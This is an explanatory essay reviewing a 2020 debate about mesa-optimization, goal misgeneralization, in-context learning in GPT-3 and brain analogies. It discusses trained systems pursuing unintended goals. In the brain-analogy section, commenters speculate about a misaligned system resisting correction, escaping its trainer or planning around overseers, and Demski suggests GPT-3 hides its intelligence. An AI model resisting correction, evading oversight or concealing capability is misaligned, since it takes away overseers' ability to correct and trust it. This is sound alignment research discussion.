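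Another intermediate definition would count any system that adjusts its behaviour as it runs to increase some quantity it receives or measures, which would exclude a photograph classifier. DeepMind's network probably meets this definition. When the researchers falsified its reward signal in the risky-lever simulation, its preferences shifted to follow the false signal. But this definition does not support Scholl's inference either, because a network that trains on tasks where the reward signal shows which option is better should learn to follow that signal. The experiments would support his conclusion only under a definition that picks out something the best policy does not need and the researchers measured, and no definition in the discussion meets both conditions.

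Learning with frozen weights therefore does not by itself count as mesa-optimization under the term's original definition, though it does under looser definitions that make the DeepMind result unsurprising.

### When skill carries over and the goal does not

Shah would have preferred to ask whether a system's capabilities generalise when its objective does not, so that it remains competent in new circumstances but uses its competence for something other than what its designers intended. He wrote that he was "continually sad but not surprised" that the Alignment Forum treated mesa-optimizers as a separate topic from this failure. The agent that skilfully navigates to red objects instead of doors fails in this way whether it plans its route or follows a habit.

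In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's "behavioral objective", the goal its behaviour appears to pursue, from the mesa-objective it uses internally. In a footnote, they write that their ultimate worry is optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it is not necessary, a test for search could miss some of the systems they were worried about.

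The DeepMind experiments hardly address Shah's question. When networks trained on one kind of bandit did badly on another, the researchers measured lost reward, which does not show whether a network had become incompetent or was competently pursuing something else. The experiment with a falsified reward signal comes closer, because the network kept adapting but its choices no longer served the real reward. However, the false signal was the network's only information about reward, so one could equally say that it kept the right goal and the researchers deceived it. A clear test has to let the agent observe the intended goal and check whether the agent ignores it.

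Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran such tests in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past it to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues collected further cases the same year in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

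Neither study had to show that its agents searched internally. But the agents' behaviour does not show exactly what they had learned to pursue. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or running to the right, and either would have led it to the coin on the training levels.

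## What did the result suggest about other systems, such as GPT-3?

Scholl's notes concerned small networks that performed bandit tasks and similar ones. Six days later, Demski published a follow-up post about what the results might mean for machine learning in general, including GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in May 2020. In the first version, Demski called the emergence of inner learners significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common in existing systems. Demski withdrew most of that claim after Shah objected, but the post still usefully explains how a trained system can adapt skilfully without searching.

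### Selection and control

Demski had argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process. One is selection, which means trying candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, which a delivery company might use to plan a route. The program puts the stops in some order, measures the total distance, changes the order slightly and measures again. Over many rounds it finds shorter routes. It can try any order, a bad attempt wastes only computing time, and the final route is all that matters.

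A heat-seeking missile cannot try out different paths in advance. It reads its sensors and adjusts its course as it flies, so a bad turn early on limits what it can do later. Demski called this control. Thermostats are simple controllers. Plants are very complicated ones, and they thrive in difficult surroundings although no part of a plant seems to represent a target. A controller can also contain selection. A chess program has to play each game well on the first attempt, which is a control problem, but it selects its moves by examining many possible continuations.

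Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers only selection. It excludes a missile that steers by formula, even one that uses a simple model of the world to track its target. Demski thought that systems begin to resemble agents before they contain search. Demski also classed the multi-armed bandit as a control problem, because the player keeps the result of every pull, including early pulls made as experiments. DeepMind's network therefore faced a control problem, but it may have solved it either by searching or by keeping a count.

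Demski never found a formal way to separate selection from control. One candidate was to define selection as offline, where only the final result counts, and control as online, where every step counts. But natural selection is clearly a case of selection, and if judged as an algorithm at all, it looks more like an online one.

A "mesa-searcher" is a trained network that searches internally, and a "mesa-controller" is one that steers effectively toward some result by any means. Wichers had objected that a simple rule could solve the Harlow task, and in the 2020 post Demski interpreted this as saying that DeepMind had shown no evidence of a mesa-searcher. Demski saw some reason to single out searchers, because a network that plans explicitly could model its own training and plan around it. But Demski also worried that researchers might find a theoretical way to rule out searchers and still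 be left with dangerous controllers.

Demski's third category was the "mesa-learner", a network that has acquired a learning algorithm, with or without search. Demski found this more worrying than a bag of thermostat-like rules, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and produce clever new behaviour. Vaniver was less sure of the contrast, replying that most reinforcement-learning algorithms look like a thermostat on top of a model and that Demski was probably "underestimating deep thermostats".

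### Why would training build a second learner?

Demski found it slightly absurd that a reinforcement-learning algorithm should produce another one inside the network it trains. The outer learner already estimates values and steers toward reward, so one might expect it to simply fill in the right values. Demski suggested two explanations. If rewards are rare, the outer learner improves slowly, and an inner learner could speed up learning by giving itself more frequent feedback. Alternatively, the outer learning rate might be too low or too inflexible, and the inner learner could adapt at a better speed.

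The rare-reward explanation does not fit the bandit tasks, where the network receives an outcome after every pull. The learning-rate explanation fits better, at least on the volatile bandit, where the network adapted faster when payoffs changed often. Vaniver had come across many schemes for adjusting learning rates but found none obviously good, and wanted to know what adjustment the network was making.

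Hubinger proposed a different explanation, which *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had already touched on. The outer learner can change the policy only after the policy has acted. If good actions within an episode require learning, the policy has to do that learning itself.

Vlad Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, objected that the outer learner doesn't have to wait until an episode ends and can update the weights after every observation. He expected that a recurrent network trained this way on bandits would still learn to learn (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*).

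Hubinger answered that even then, the outer learner can respond to an action only after the network has taken it. So if any reasonably fast program that comes close to the best policy has to perform some operation *f* before it acts, the policy itself must perform *f*. Mikulik accepted this but doubted that *f* could be learning. He reasoned that learning suggests a lasting change, which affects behaviour only from the next step onward, and by then the outer learner could have made the same change to the weights.

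Hubinger offered language modelling as a counterexample. To predict what a person will write next, a model has to learn from the prompt what that person is trying to do, without any update to its weights. Mikulik conceded the point and imagined giving a future model some new mathematical definitions and asking for original proofs. But a model can learn in this everyday sense without running an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm, which was what Demski had set out to explain.

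Mikulik's explanation was that weight updates are a poor way to keep track of what happens within an episode. On the 75/25 bandit, a recurrent network can keep the running count as a number in its activations. Storing the same count in its weights would take small adjustments to thousands of connections, which may not be arranged so that such adjustments can produce the right count. The weights also carry over to the next episode, where the other arm may be the good one, so an adjustment that helps in one episode is as likely to hurt in the next. The outer learner therefore does better to settle on weights that suit every episode and use the activations to track which arm is currently better.

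Mikulik suggested comparing the recurrent networks with MAML, a form of meta-learning that searches for starting weights from which a few ordinary updates can teach the network a new task. If MAML trained a network without memory on bandits, it would presumably find starting weights that let ordinary updates keep the count. That would show that weights can keep the count if training prepares them for it.

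Branwen did not find this very mysterious, because a specialized algorithm can be much more efficient than a general one. The network that controlled OpenAI's robotic hand probably adapted to changed physics several orders of magnitude faster than its training algorithm could have by continuing to update the weights. But the network's skill would be useless in the video game Dota 2, where the training algorithm would still work. Branwen's explanation is compatible with Mikulik's, and both follow from the point that the best policy for these tasks depends on history. The two explanations give little reason to expect an inner learner to do well outside its family of tasks.

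### Four possible differences between the two cases

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). If a user typed a few English words with their French translations and ended with "cheese", the model would continue with the French word. The model's weights do not change when it reads the examples, but its answers tend to improve. Researchers call this in-context learning.

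Demski noticed an inconsistency in how people reacted. Kokotajlo had called learning with frozen weights a big deal, and Branwen had replied that GPT-3 did it too. Despite all the discussion of GPT-3 that summer, Demski had seen only speculative remarks about mesa-optimization in it. If improvement with frozen weights is alarming in an agent that plays for reward, it is odd that it causes so little concern in a text predictor. Demski considered four differences that might justify the weaker reaction to GPT-3.

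Text prediction sounds benign, so people imagine that an inner learner in GPT-3 notices patterns, while one in a game-playing agent pursues goals. Demski called this distinction "completely spurious", and Hubinger agreed, having long thought that language modelling met all the conditions for producing mesa-optimizers. Neither gave much of an argument in the thread. The systems did differ in at least one way. DeepMind's network received reward as an input and changed its choices to follow it, even when researchers falsified the signal, whereas GPT-3 had no such input. This makes it easier to say what the DeepMind network was adapting toward, but it does not show that only one of the networks searched.

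Another difference is memory. A recurrent network carries its activations forward, but GPT-3 keeps no private notes about earlier text and has to work everything out from the text in front of it. Branwen replied that this hardly matters, because a recurrent network's memory is itself worked out from the history. The two-button example shows why. After two outcomes that favour left and two that favour right, the recurrent unit has the value −0.65. A network without memory that sees the whole list can get the same number in a single calculation:

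0.8³ + 0.8² − 0.8 − 1 ≈ −0.65

One commenter objected with a game in which a player announces a scrambled version of a secret number and later has to reveal the number. If the scrambling is practically impossible to reverse, a recurrent network can win by remembering its secret, but a network that sees only the announcement cannot recover the number. The commenter then withdrew the objection, because the second network can also win if its input includes the random numbers that produced the secret. Another commenter thought the practical difference was that a recurrent network would control its own memory, while GPT-3 does not control its history. This might matter for oversight, because people can read text more easily than activations, but it does not affect whether GPT-3 can learn from examples.

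Demski took more seriously the possibility that apparent learning is just good prediction. To show how one gradually becomes the other, Demski imagined a system with fixed weights that forecasts whether the next day will be rainy or sunny, in a series of worlds with increasingly complicated weather.

| Weather | What a good forecaster does | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Rain always lasts exactly two days | Predicts rain after the first rainy day and sun after the second | A fixed rule |
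| Rain tends to follow rain, and sun tends to follow sun | Expects more rain after a single rainy day | Learning from one example |
| The longer the rain has lasted, the more likely it is to continue | Becomes more confident of rain with each rainy day | Steady improvement with more examples |
| The pattern drifts, so that rain and sun sometimes alternate and sometimes follow a longer cycle | Works out from recent days which pattern now holds | A general learning algorithm |

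Suppose that in the third world the chance of more rain is 60% after one rainy day, 70% after two and 80% after three. The forecaster's predictions get better every day during a rainy spell. An observer could plot this improvement as a learning curve, but the forecaster is only looking up a number in a three-entry table.

The fourth world contains too many patterns for a table. Demski thought that even there the system might just have a very good model of the weather, with no new agent or second reinforcement-learning algorithm inside it. But at some level of complexity, a general ability to adapt may be easier to acquire than a separate response to every pattern, and Demski was willing to consider the term mesa-optimization for that case. A rising learning curve alone is therefore weak evidence of mesa-optimization, because the same kind of curve appears in worlds that require very different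 amounts of internal machinery.

### Has GPT-3 learned a task or located it?

Demski drew a fourth possible difference from *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. As Demski summarized the argument, GPT-3 learned some arithmetic in training, and probably uses the sums in a prompt to recognize the task rather than to learn it. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay on GPT-3 instead describes the model's abilities as learning to learn.

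Brown and colleagues wrote that it was ambiguous whether GPT-3 learns new tasks "from scratch" when given a prompt or recognizes tasks from its training, and that the answer might vary by task. Translation clearly has to come from training, but unscrambling words and using invented ones seemed more likely to be learned from scratch.

For a single task, it is hard to draw the line between locating a known skill and learning a new one. A prompt that contains "12 + 7 = 19" only has to remind a model of addition. If the prompt instead used the plus sign to mean "multiply the numbers and add one", the model would have to work out a rule it had perhaps never seen, but it could do so by combining operations it already knew. Demski found GPT-3's literary parodies of *Harry Potter* hard to classify. The model relied heavily on knowledge from training and could not have relearned the skill in an alien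 language, yet it performed a new task well after a minimal demonstration. One reader added that human reasoning might also be just a very good conditional model, in which case location and learning would differ in degree rather than in kind.

Demski still thought the distinction was meaningful and wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for systems with a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski wrote "I have no idea" about how to classify DeepMind's networks by the post's own logic.

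Work from 2025 treats locating a known task and learning a new one as two strategies that the same kind of model can acquire. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, on mixtures of simple tasks. One strategy identifies which training task the model is facing, and the other can also handle new tasks of the same kind. More variety in training favours the general strategy, although a model may go back to relying on memorized tasks if training continues. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested large language models and concluded that in-context learning is learning in a mathematical sense but has limited ability to generalize to unfamiliar tasks. So nostalgebraist's account fits some models and prompts, but not all. Even the general strategy in the Wurgaft study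 handles new examples of a familiar kind of problem, much as DeepMind's networks handled new payoff probabilities.

### Why the distinction matters for safety tests

Vaniver's version of the distinction, in the comments on *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, was part of a broader worry about safety guarantees. Vaniver described training as a search through many possible networks, and mesa-optimization as the case in which the resulting network searches through a different set of options. Engineers might restrict the first search, but the restriction might not apply to the second.

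Suppose a company tests a model and finds that it cannot operate a certain industrial machine. If the model can only locate tasks it already knows, thorough testing might find them all. But if it can learn tasks, a user might paste in the machine's manual and give the model an ability it lacked during the test, without changing its weights.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a related problem with safety testing. Developers usually freeze a model's weights, test it and then release it, but a model that keeps updating its weights while it serves users may no longer be the model that passed the tests. Vaniver's concern is in one way harder to address, because freezing the weights would not remove it.

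### Demski's revised conclusion

Demski replied to Shah that they mostly agreed. Demski admitted not reading the DeepMind paper closely enough to see exactly what the researchers had done, and said that something as modest as a multi-armed bandit should have been expected. The revised post states that there is only a little evidence that mesa-optimization is common in existing systems.

Demski was still significantly more inclined to expect inner alignment problems than before, having previously thought of inner alignment failure as a "black swan event". The reasoning now relied on a spectrum, with a program that looks at the ball in Pong to decide where to move at one end and a system that can learn almost anything as it runs at the other. Training data closely constrains a system that only works out which task it faces, while a system that learns as it runs has more freedom to be good at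 something its designers did not intend. Demski saw no reason to expect systems to stop moving toward the learning end.

Shah found this reasonable and wondered how else one could think about it. The change of mind came more from an argument than from data, so its merit depends mainly on whether that argument is sound. Later language models learn more from their prompts than GPT-3 did, which supports Demski's expectation about the trend. There is less support for the step from more learning to more misaligned goals, since a system could get better at both learning and working out what people want.

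Shah then asked whether Demski had also become more confident that alignment problems would appear in real systems well before those systems could take over the world. Shah considered this a key claim for people who are relatively optimistic about alignment, and expected many at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to reject it. Demski had already suggested something similar in the post, calling the apparent evidence bad news because it made the problem more likely, but good news because researchers might have time to develop countermeasures while misaligned systems were only moderately capable.

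Others in the thread suspected that the real disagreement was over whether people would manage to fix the problems once they noticed them. Yudkowsky seemed to expect that people would see the problems and patch them unsuccessfully. An early warning helps only if researchers then understand the cause and fix it properly. One commenter guessed there was about an 85% chance that the problems would be effectively intractable for the next 40 years or so. Another gave about a 90% chance that there would be no problems or that people could fix them in that time, but this estimate covered only neural networks and the task of getting one system to do what one person intends. Both said they were making up the numbers.

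### Dropping the requirement for search

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski went further and argued that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer does not require explicit search. Demski wrote that "search" is too ambiguous because methods of solving problems form a continuum. A program can try every option, try only promising ones, close in on an answer in a few steps, calculate it directly as in calculus, follow a decision tree, or look it up in a table. Demski proposed that the definition should cover all these methods, reasoning that a controller is as concerning as an equally effective searcher.

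Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this definition covers any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are completely short-sighted, such as a program that answers each question without regard to what happens afterwards. He did not settle on an exact definition of short-sightedness.

Anyone using a broad definition also has to explain how a network without search could become skilled at pursuing the wrong goal, since training would not have rewarded it for memorizing strategies for that goal. Demski answered that realistic networks compress what they learn. A network may store its knowledge of the world separately from its goal and combine the two by direct calculation, so that better knowledge makes it more effective whatever the goal is. Demski thought that an explicitly represented goal might be more practical to define and prevent.

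Demski applied the broader view to GPT-3, saying it was almost certainly "hiding its intelligence" in small ways. Given a prompt with spelling mistakes, it tends to continue with more of them, although it can spell. Demski imagined training a second model to predict which answers get upvotes on question-and-answer sites, then using its predictions to adjust GPT-3. If GPT-3 then gave much better answers, Demski would take this as significant evidence that it had contained a kind of inner optimizer all along. Ajeya Cotra, whose research proposal Demski was discussing, cautioned that an image classifier also contains more information about pictures than its labels reveal, and few people would call it an optimizer.

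Companies have since made training on human ratings a standard step, and it makes language models more helpful. This supports Demski's view that the original models knew more than they showed. It is weaker evidence of an inner optimizer, because a model that has learned to imitate both careful and careless writers may only need to learn which to imitate.

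## What did the comparison with the brain add?

Scholl had a second argument, which would hold even if DeepMind's network only kept a running count. People clearly search in the narrow sense at least sometimes, for example when they compare routes to the airport. In the comments on *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Scholl reasoned that if dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex into a learner of its own, and people use it to search, then the only known general intelligence contains a learned optimizer. Capable artificial learners may therefore contain one too.

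### What the argument needs

The argument relies on four premises, and any of them could fail without the others.

| Premise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The prefrontal cortex can learn through its activity alone | Learning from one trial to the next stops when experimenters block changes to its connections |
| Dopamine, by signalling errors about reward, builds this ability | Genes or another kind of learning build it |
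| People search with the learner that dopamine has built | Planning depends on something else, or the prefrontal learner only tracks the situation and triggers habits |
| Capable AI systems will resemble the brain in this way | The arrangement is peculiar to brains, or engineers reach the same abilities by another route |

The 2018 simulations mainly bear on the premise about dopamine. They show that training on reward can produce a network that adapts much as animals do, so the proposal is at least workable. But Shah's argument from the best policy also limits what the resemblance can prove. An animal and a network that are both good at a task will make similar choices, however they learned it. Both must also track recent rewards, so it is not very surprising that neurons and artificial units carry similar information. Researchers have to interfere with real brains to find out what trains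 the prefrontal cortex.

The premise about AI is hard to test. The brain is only one example, so it shows that a general intelligence can work in a certain way, but not that it must. Byrnes also expected engineers to program the learning algorithm themselves.

### Where are the failures?

Scholl saw a puzzle in his own argument. If every human brain contains a learned optimizer, then billions of people have had a system that could pursue the wrong goal. He wondered why people do not regularly suffer catastrophic inner alignment failures.

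Yudkowsky answered that humanity is itself such a failure by evolution's standard. Scholl replied that he had a different kind of failure in mind. Evolution could have failed to align people with its objective even if, within each brain, dopamine had succeeded in aligning the prefrontal cortex.

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020), a review by the 2018 paper's first author, describes a hierarchy of learning that makes the distinction easier to see. Evolution learns over many generations and supplies abilities such as a basic grasp of physics. Within a lifetime, a person learns general skills, such as how to find the way around a city. Those skills then help the person quickly learn a particular task, such as finding a certain restaurant in a new city. Each level trains the one below it, so a mismatch can arise between any two adjacent levels. For example, a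 couple who use contraception are failing by evolution's standard but may be doing very well by that of their dopamine systems.

Evolution also has far fewer opportunities to correct what it produces. Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the evolution of human abilities is a bad analogy for AI training. The animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, and the results are lost when they die. Differences in reproduction then slightly change the mix of traits. Pope was writing about sudden jumps in ability, but the difference in feedback matters for goals too. Selection can act on a person's decision to remain childless only after it is too late to change that person's mind, whereas dopamine can respond to individual outcomes throughout life.

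Demski questioned whether an inner alignment failure would look like a catastrophe. A misaligned inner system could function well because it would be good at achieving its own goals. A person whose prefrontal cortex had drifted away from the goals that dopamine rewards would still hold down a job, make friends and avoid traffic, since these help with almost any goal. Demski thought failure should be measured by how well the person did by the standard of dopamine reward.

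Dopamine responds to surprise, so one would have to measure the reward itself, and even then the results would be odd. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, had given the example of someone who refuses to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. Byrnes imagined that an all-powerful alien had designed the human brain to make people take the drug, by installing a desire for it in anyone who tries it. People can defeat this design by working out how it operates and never trying the drug. By Demski's measure, this refusal could be an inner alignment failure, although most people would call it good sense. Such failures might be common and go unnoticed because people judge them from the prefrontal cortex's perspective.

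Kaj Sotala, another commenter, suggested that the outer learner corrects the inner one before much can go wrong. DeepMind froze its network's weights during tests, but the connections in a brain keep changing. Sotala thought that if the prefrontal cortex began to pursue something unrewarding, dopamine would weaken the connections responsible within days. Scholl doubted that such corrections would still work as systems grew stronger.

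The drug example supports Scholl's doubt, because the brain creates the new desire only after the person has taken the drug, and someone with enough foresight won't take it. Byrnes noted that practically every "productivity hack" is a way of manipulating one's own future reward signals. He also said he would vow today that if "making the world a better place" ever stopped feeling fulfilling, he would alter his brain to make it fulfilling again. He had no such attachment to liking chocolate. People evidently accept correction of some goals but would resist correction of others if they could.

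A commenter called Pongo wondered whether continual correction might at least make misalignment easier to catch. Unlike a system with fixed goals, which can wait, a misaligned system whose trainer keeps adjusting it has a reason to escape quickly, and may try clumsily before it is strong enough to succeed. Byrnes thought this would be good news but did not want to rely on it. A system might take a long time to understand how people were correcting it, and by then it might be skilled enough to plan around them.

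### Steered optimizers

Byrnes did not think "mesa-optimizer" was the right term for the prefrontal cortex. His post, published a month before Scholl's notes, contrasts two ways an AI system could end up with an optimizer inside it. He called a system an optimizer if it uses foresight to search over possible actions, at least some of the time, so the optimizers in both cases search in the narrow sense.

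| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the inner algorithm comes from | The outer layer discovers it | Programmers write it |
| What the outer layer does | Scores each run, then edits the inner algorithm | Watches the inner layer as it runs and sends it rewards or other signals |
| Number of training runs | Probably millions | As few as one |
| What the inner layer wants | Possibly nothing, and programmers do not know by default | Goals it has formed from the signals, but programmers do not know which by default |

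Programmers might have to steer such a system because they cannot write its goal into the code. Suppose they want it to make paperclips. If it builds its understanding of the world from scratch, it has no concept of a paperclip when they switch it on, so they have to use rewards to point it toward paperclips as it learns.

In Byrnes's account, the human brain fits both columns, but at different levels. Evolution searched over algorithms and produced the whole brain. Within the brain, older structures beneath the cortex steer the neocortex, the outer layer that includes the prefrontal cortex. When a person finds a new food delicious, these older structures in effect install a new goal in the neocortex, which may then make elaborate plans to get more of it, such as going to a different shop.

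Byrnes rejected the term "mesa-optimizer" at the level Scholl was discussing, because a mesa-optimizer is something that training discovers. If Byrnes is right, a newborn's neocortex already has its learning algorithm, and dopamine influences which goals it learns. That would contradict the premise that dopamine creates the learning algorithm, and it would make the brain a poor example of one learning algorithm creating another within a lifetime.

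A steered optimizer can still be unsafe because it can form goals that differ from the ones its rewards were meant to teach. Byrnes argued that "inner alignment" should cover this case too. He also doubted that perfect alignment with the steering signal would be desirable. A person aligned in this way would want whatever the lower brain rewards, which he thought was close to hedonism, and a similar AI system would have a motive to tamper with its own reward signal. Byrnes preferred to steer a system toward its programmers' intentions.

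### Learning in activity

Neuroscientists have since tested parts of the 2018 theory in animals. The clearest support is for the premise that the prefrontal cortex can learn through its activity. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, studied a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Mice chose between two water spouts, one more likely to have a reward waiting. The better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over many daily sessions, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a spout.

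The researchers then separated slow learning across sessions from fast learning within them. They gave orbitofrontal neurons a light-sensitive protein that blocks an enzyme needed to strengthen connections, and switched it on for three seconds after every choice. Five mice received this treatment throughout 30 training sessions, and five others were controls. The two groups performed alike for the first five sessions, but then the treated mice fell behind. The researchers detected no change in performance when they treated five mice that had already mastered the task.

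In another experiment, the researchers temporarily silenced the area on about 13% of trials. Trained mice then largely stopped using their reward history and fell back on a habitual preference for one side. Changes to the connections therefore seem to matter when a mouse is learning how to learn from the spouts, and activity seems to matter when it uses that skill, as the 2018 theory predicts.

This result has limits. The treatment may not have blocked every kind of change in the connections, and a test on five trained mice could miss a small effect. The mice also largely recovered their use of reward history in the trials that followed a silenced one, which suggests that other brain areas had kept a record of it. The prefrontal cortex may therefore be less self-contained than DeepMind's network. Byrnes could also accept the findings, since a mouse might use an inborn learning algorithm to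 become familiar with the task. Hattori and colleagues blocked changes in connections without interfering with dopamine, so they did not test whether dopamine does the training.

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) tracked the fast learner as it changed. Four rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. After the rats had learned to find the best patch, the researchers made each patch's rewards run low while a rat stayed there and recover while it was elsewhere. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials while the researchers recorded 70 to 500 prefrontal neurons a day.

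Sun and colleagues could estimate from this activity how attractive it was to leave the current patch. Early on, a reward made leaving less attractive, as expected of an animal that simply repeats what has worked. After several days, leaving became more attractive even after a reward, because the patch was about to run low. In three of the four rats, the activity also came to reflect a patch's recovery before the rat had sampled it again. Experience had changed how the prefrontal cortex responded to the same outcome, which supports the idea of a trained inner learner. But Sun and colleagues did not investigate what had changed in the connections, or whether dopamine had caused the change.

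### Is dopamine the trainer?

Wang and colleagues had proposed a direct test in their 2018 paper. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, then interfering with dopamine while an animal first learns the two-step task should prevent model-based behaviour from developing. They also predicted that disabling the prefrontal cortex should remove signs of model-based knowledge from dopamine signals.

In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) manipulated dopamine in mice that already knew a version of the two-step task. In this version, the mice first chose between left and right, and an upper and a lower reward port replaced the two rooms. Recordings showed that a reward at one port lowered the dopamine response to reaching the other port on the next trial. The mice had apparently inferred that a reward at one port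 meant the other was less likely to give one.

The researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons in seven mice and compared them with five controls. Activation just after the left-or-right choice made a mouse more likely to repeat that choice. Activation when the outcome was announced, which was when dopamine responses to real rewards were largest, had no significant effect on the next choice. The data were about 21 times more likely if this stimulation had no effect on later choices than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting dopamine at the same moment, in another seven mice and five controls, also made no difference, with odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of no effect.

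Rewards still strongly influenced what the mice did next, so the information must have reached the decision by another route. This supports the premise that fast learning happens in neural activity. At least in this task, it counts against the suggestion on DeepMind's website that dopamine also carries reward information to the inner learner. The theory never depended on that suggestion, since Wang and colleagues had pointed out in the paper that the taste of juice could provide the same information.

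Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also built a model in which dopamine does not train the cortex. One network, representing the prefrontal cortex, learned to predict what the mouse would observe next. A second network, representing deeper structures called the basal ganglia, used reward prediction errors to learn which action to take. With both networks' weights frozen, the model reproduced the main results. The first network had learned to track which port was good because this helped it predict outcomes, and the second used that information to choose actions.

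The model explains why stimulation mattered only at certain moments. A dopamine burst makes the mouse more likely to repeat its latest action in the same situation, so a burst just after a left choice makes another left choice more likely. By the time the outcome arrives, the latest action is a poke at the upper or lower port, and strengthening that action doesn't affect the next choice between left and right.

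If this account is correct, training does turn the prefrontal cortex into a fast learner, but the training objective is prediction. Scholl's puzzle would then change, because there would be no reason to expect the prefrontal cortex to share the dopamine system's goals. The brain would also look less like DeepMind's network and more like a language model that learns to predict text before people train it on ratings. The model's success does not show that the brain works this way, though, since networks trained differently can produce the same behaviour.

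Other findings make the contrast between reward and prediction less sharp. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo and colleagues recorded dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting both these cues and reward. Dopamine might therefore help train a predictive system too. That would preserve a role for dopamine but not the purely reward-based training of the 2018 model. The researchers also found that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex supported one of the dopamine signals that reflected inferred value, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' prediction that the prefrontal cortex informs dopamine.

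The evidence that dopamine drives learning in the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia, is much stronger. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) describes a large body of work in which dopamine adjusts the connections from the cortex to the striatum. The 2018 theory includes parts of the striatum in the prefrontal network, so these findings are compatible with it, but they do not show that dopamine shapes the recurrent connections within the cortex. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) note in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* that some predictions of the standard account of dopamine conflict with experimental results.

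None of these experiments interfered with dopamine during the first stage of learning to see whether a fast learner would still develop. The premise that dopamine builds the learner has held up less well than the premise that the learner exists, partly because of this gap but mainly because there is now a plausible alternative explanation.

### What about search?

The animal experiments offer little support for the premise that this learner searches. In the model by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, the prefrontal network makes a prediction only after the system has chosen an action, and uses it only for training. It never compares the likely results of going left and right, but its choices still look model-based, as do those of the latent-state agent of Akam and colleagues. Wang wrote in her 2020 review that there is little distinction in reinforcement learning between the fastest kind of inner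 learning and working out which hidden state one is in.

The learner may also extend beyond the prefrontal cortex. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024) reports that mice rely on part of the hippocampus, better known for its role in memory, to infer the hidden state of a two-armed bandit.

People can plan, whether or not mice do in these tasks, but Scholl's argument holds only if their planning comes from a system trained by reward during their lifetime. If the ability is largely inborn, as Byrnes believed, then evolution was the training process that produced it, and Hubinger and colleagues had already used the comparison with evolution in 2019.

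## Have later experiments found search inside trained networks?

Scholl thought a network's behaviour could show whether it was searching, but Shah and Hubinger thought it could not. Resolving this disagreement required looking inside a network. Several groups have since done so, and the best evidence of learned search comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game.

### What would count as evidence

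Researchers often start with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as where an agent will be ten moves later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that only recites 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though reciting them takes no planning. Researchers therefore also edit the activations that seem to hold a plan and check whether the behaviour changes to match. They can also test the network on problems unlike those it trained on, where stored responses should fail.

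A plan that passes these tests may not come from search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. For example, someone who drives to work by the usual route without comparing it to others has a plan but hasn't searched.

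### Bandits and prediction tasks

The closest follow-up to the DeepMind result appeared later in 2020, led by Mikulik, who had debated inner learners with Hubinger. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the flips of a biased coin, and four two-armed bandits. The tasks were simple enough to calculate the optimal policy. The networks were trained to predict accurately or maximize total reward over 20-step episodes, with no separate credit for planning. After training, they behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

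Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal states of the meta-trained network and the ideal agent. They trained a small translator network to convert one agent's state into the other's, and checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translation from the meta-trained network to the ideal agent worked very well, but translation in the other direction was less reliable, probably because the meta-trained network stores more than it needs. For example, an ideal predictor has the same record, two heads and one tail, whether it saw heads, tails, heads or tails, heads, heads. The meta-trained network may be in a different state after each sequence, so the ideal agent's record doesn't determine the network's state.

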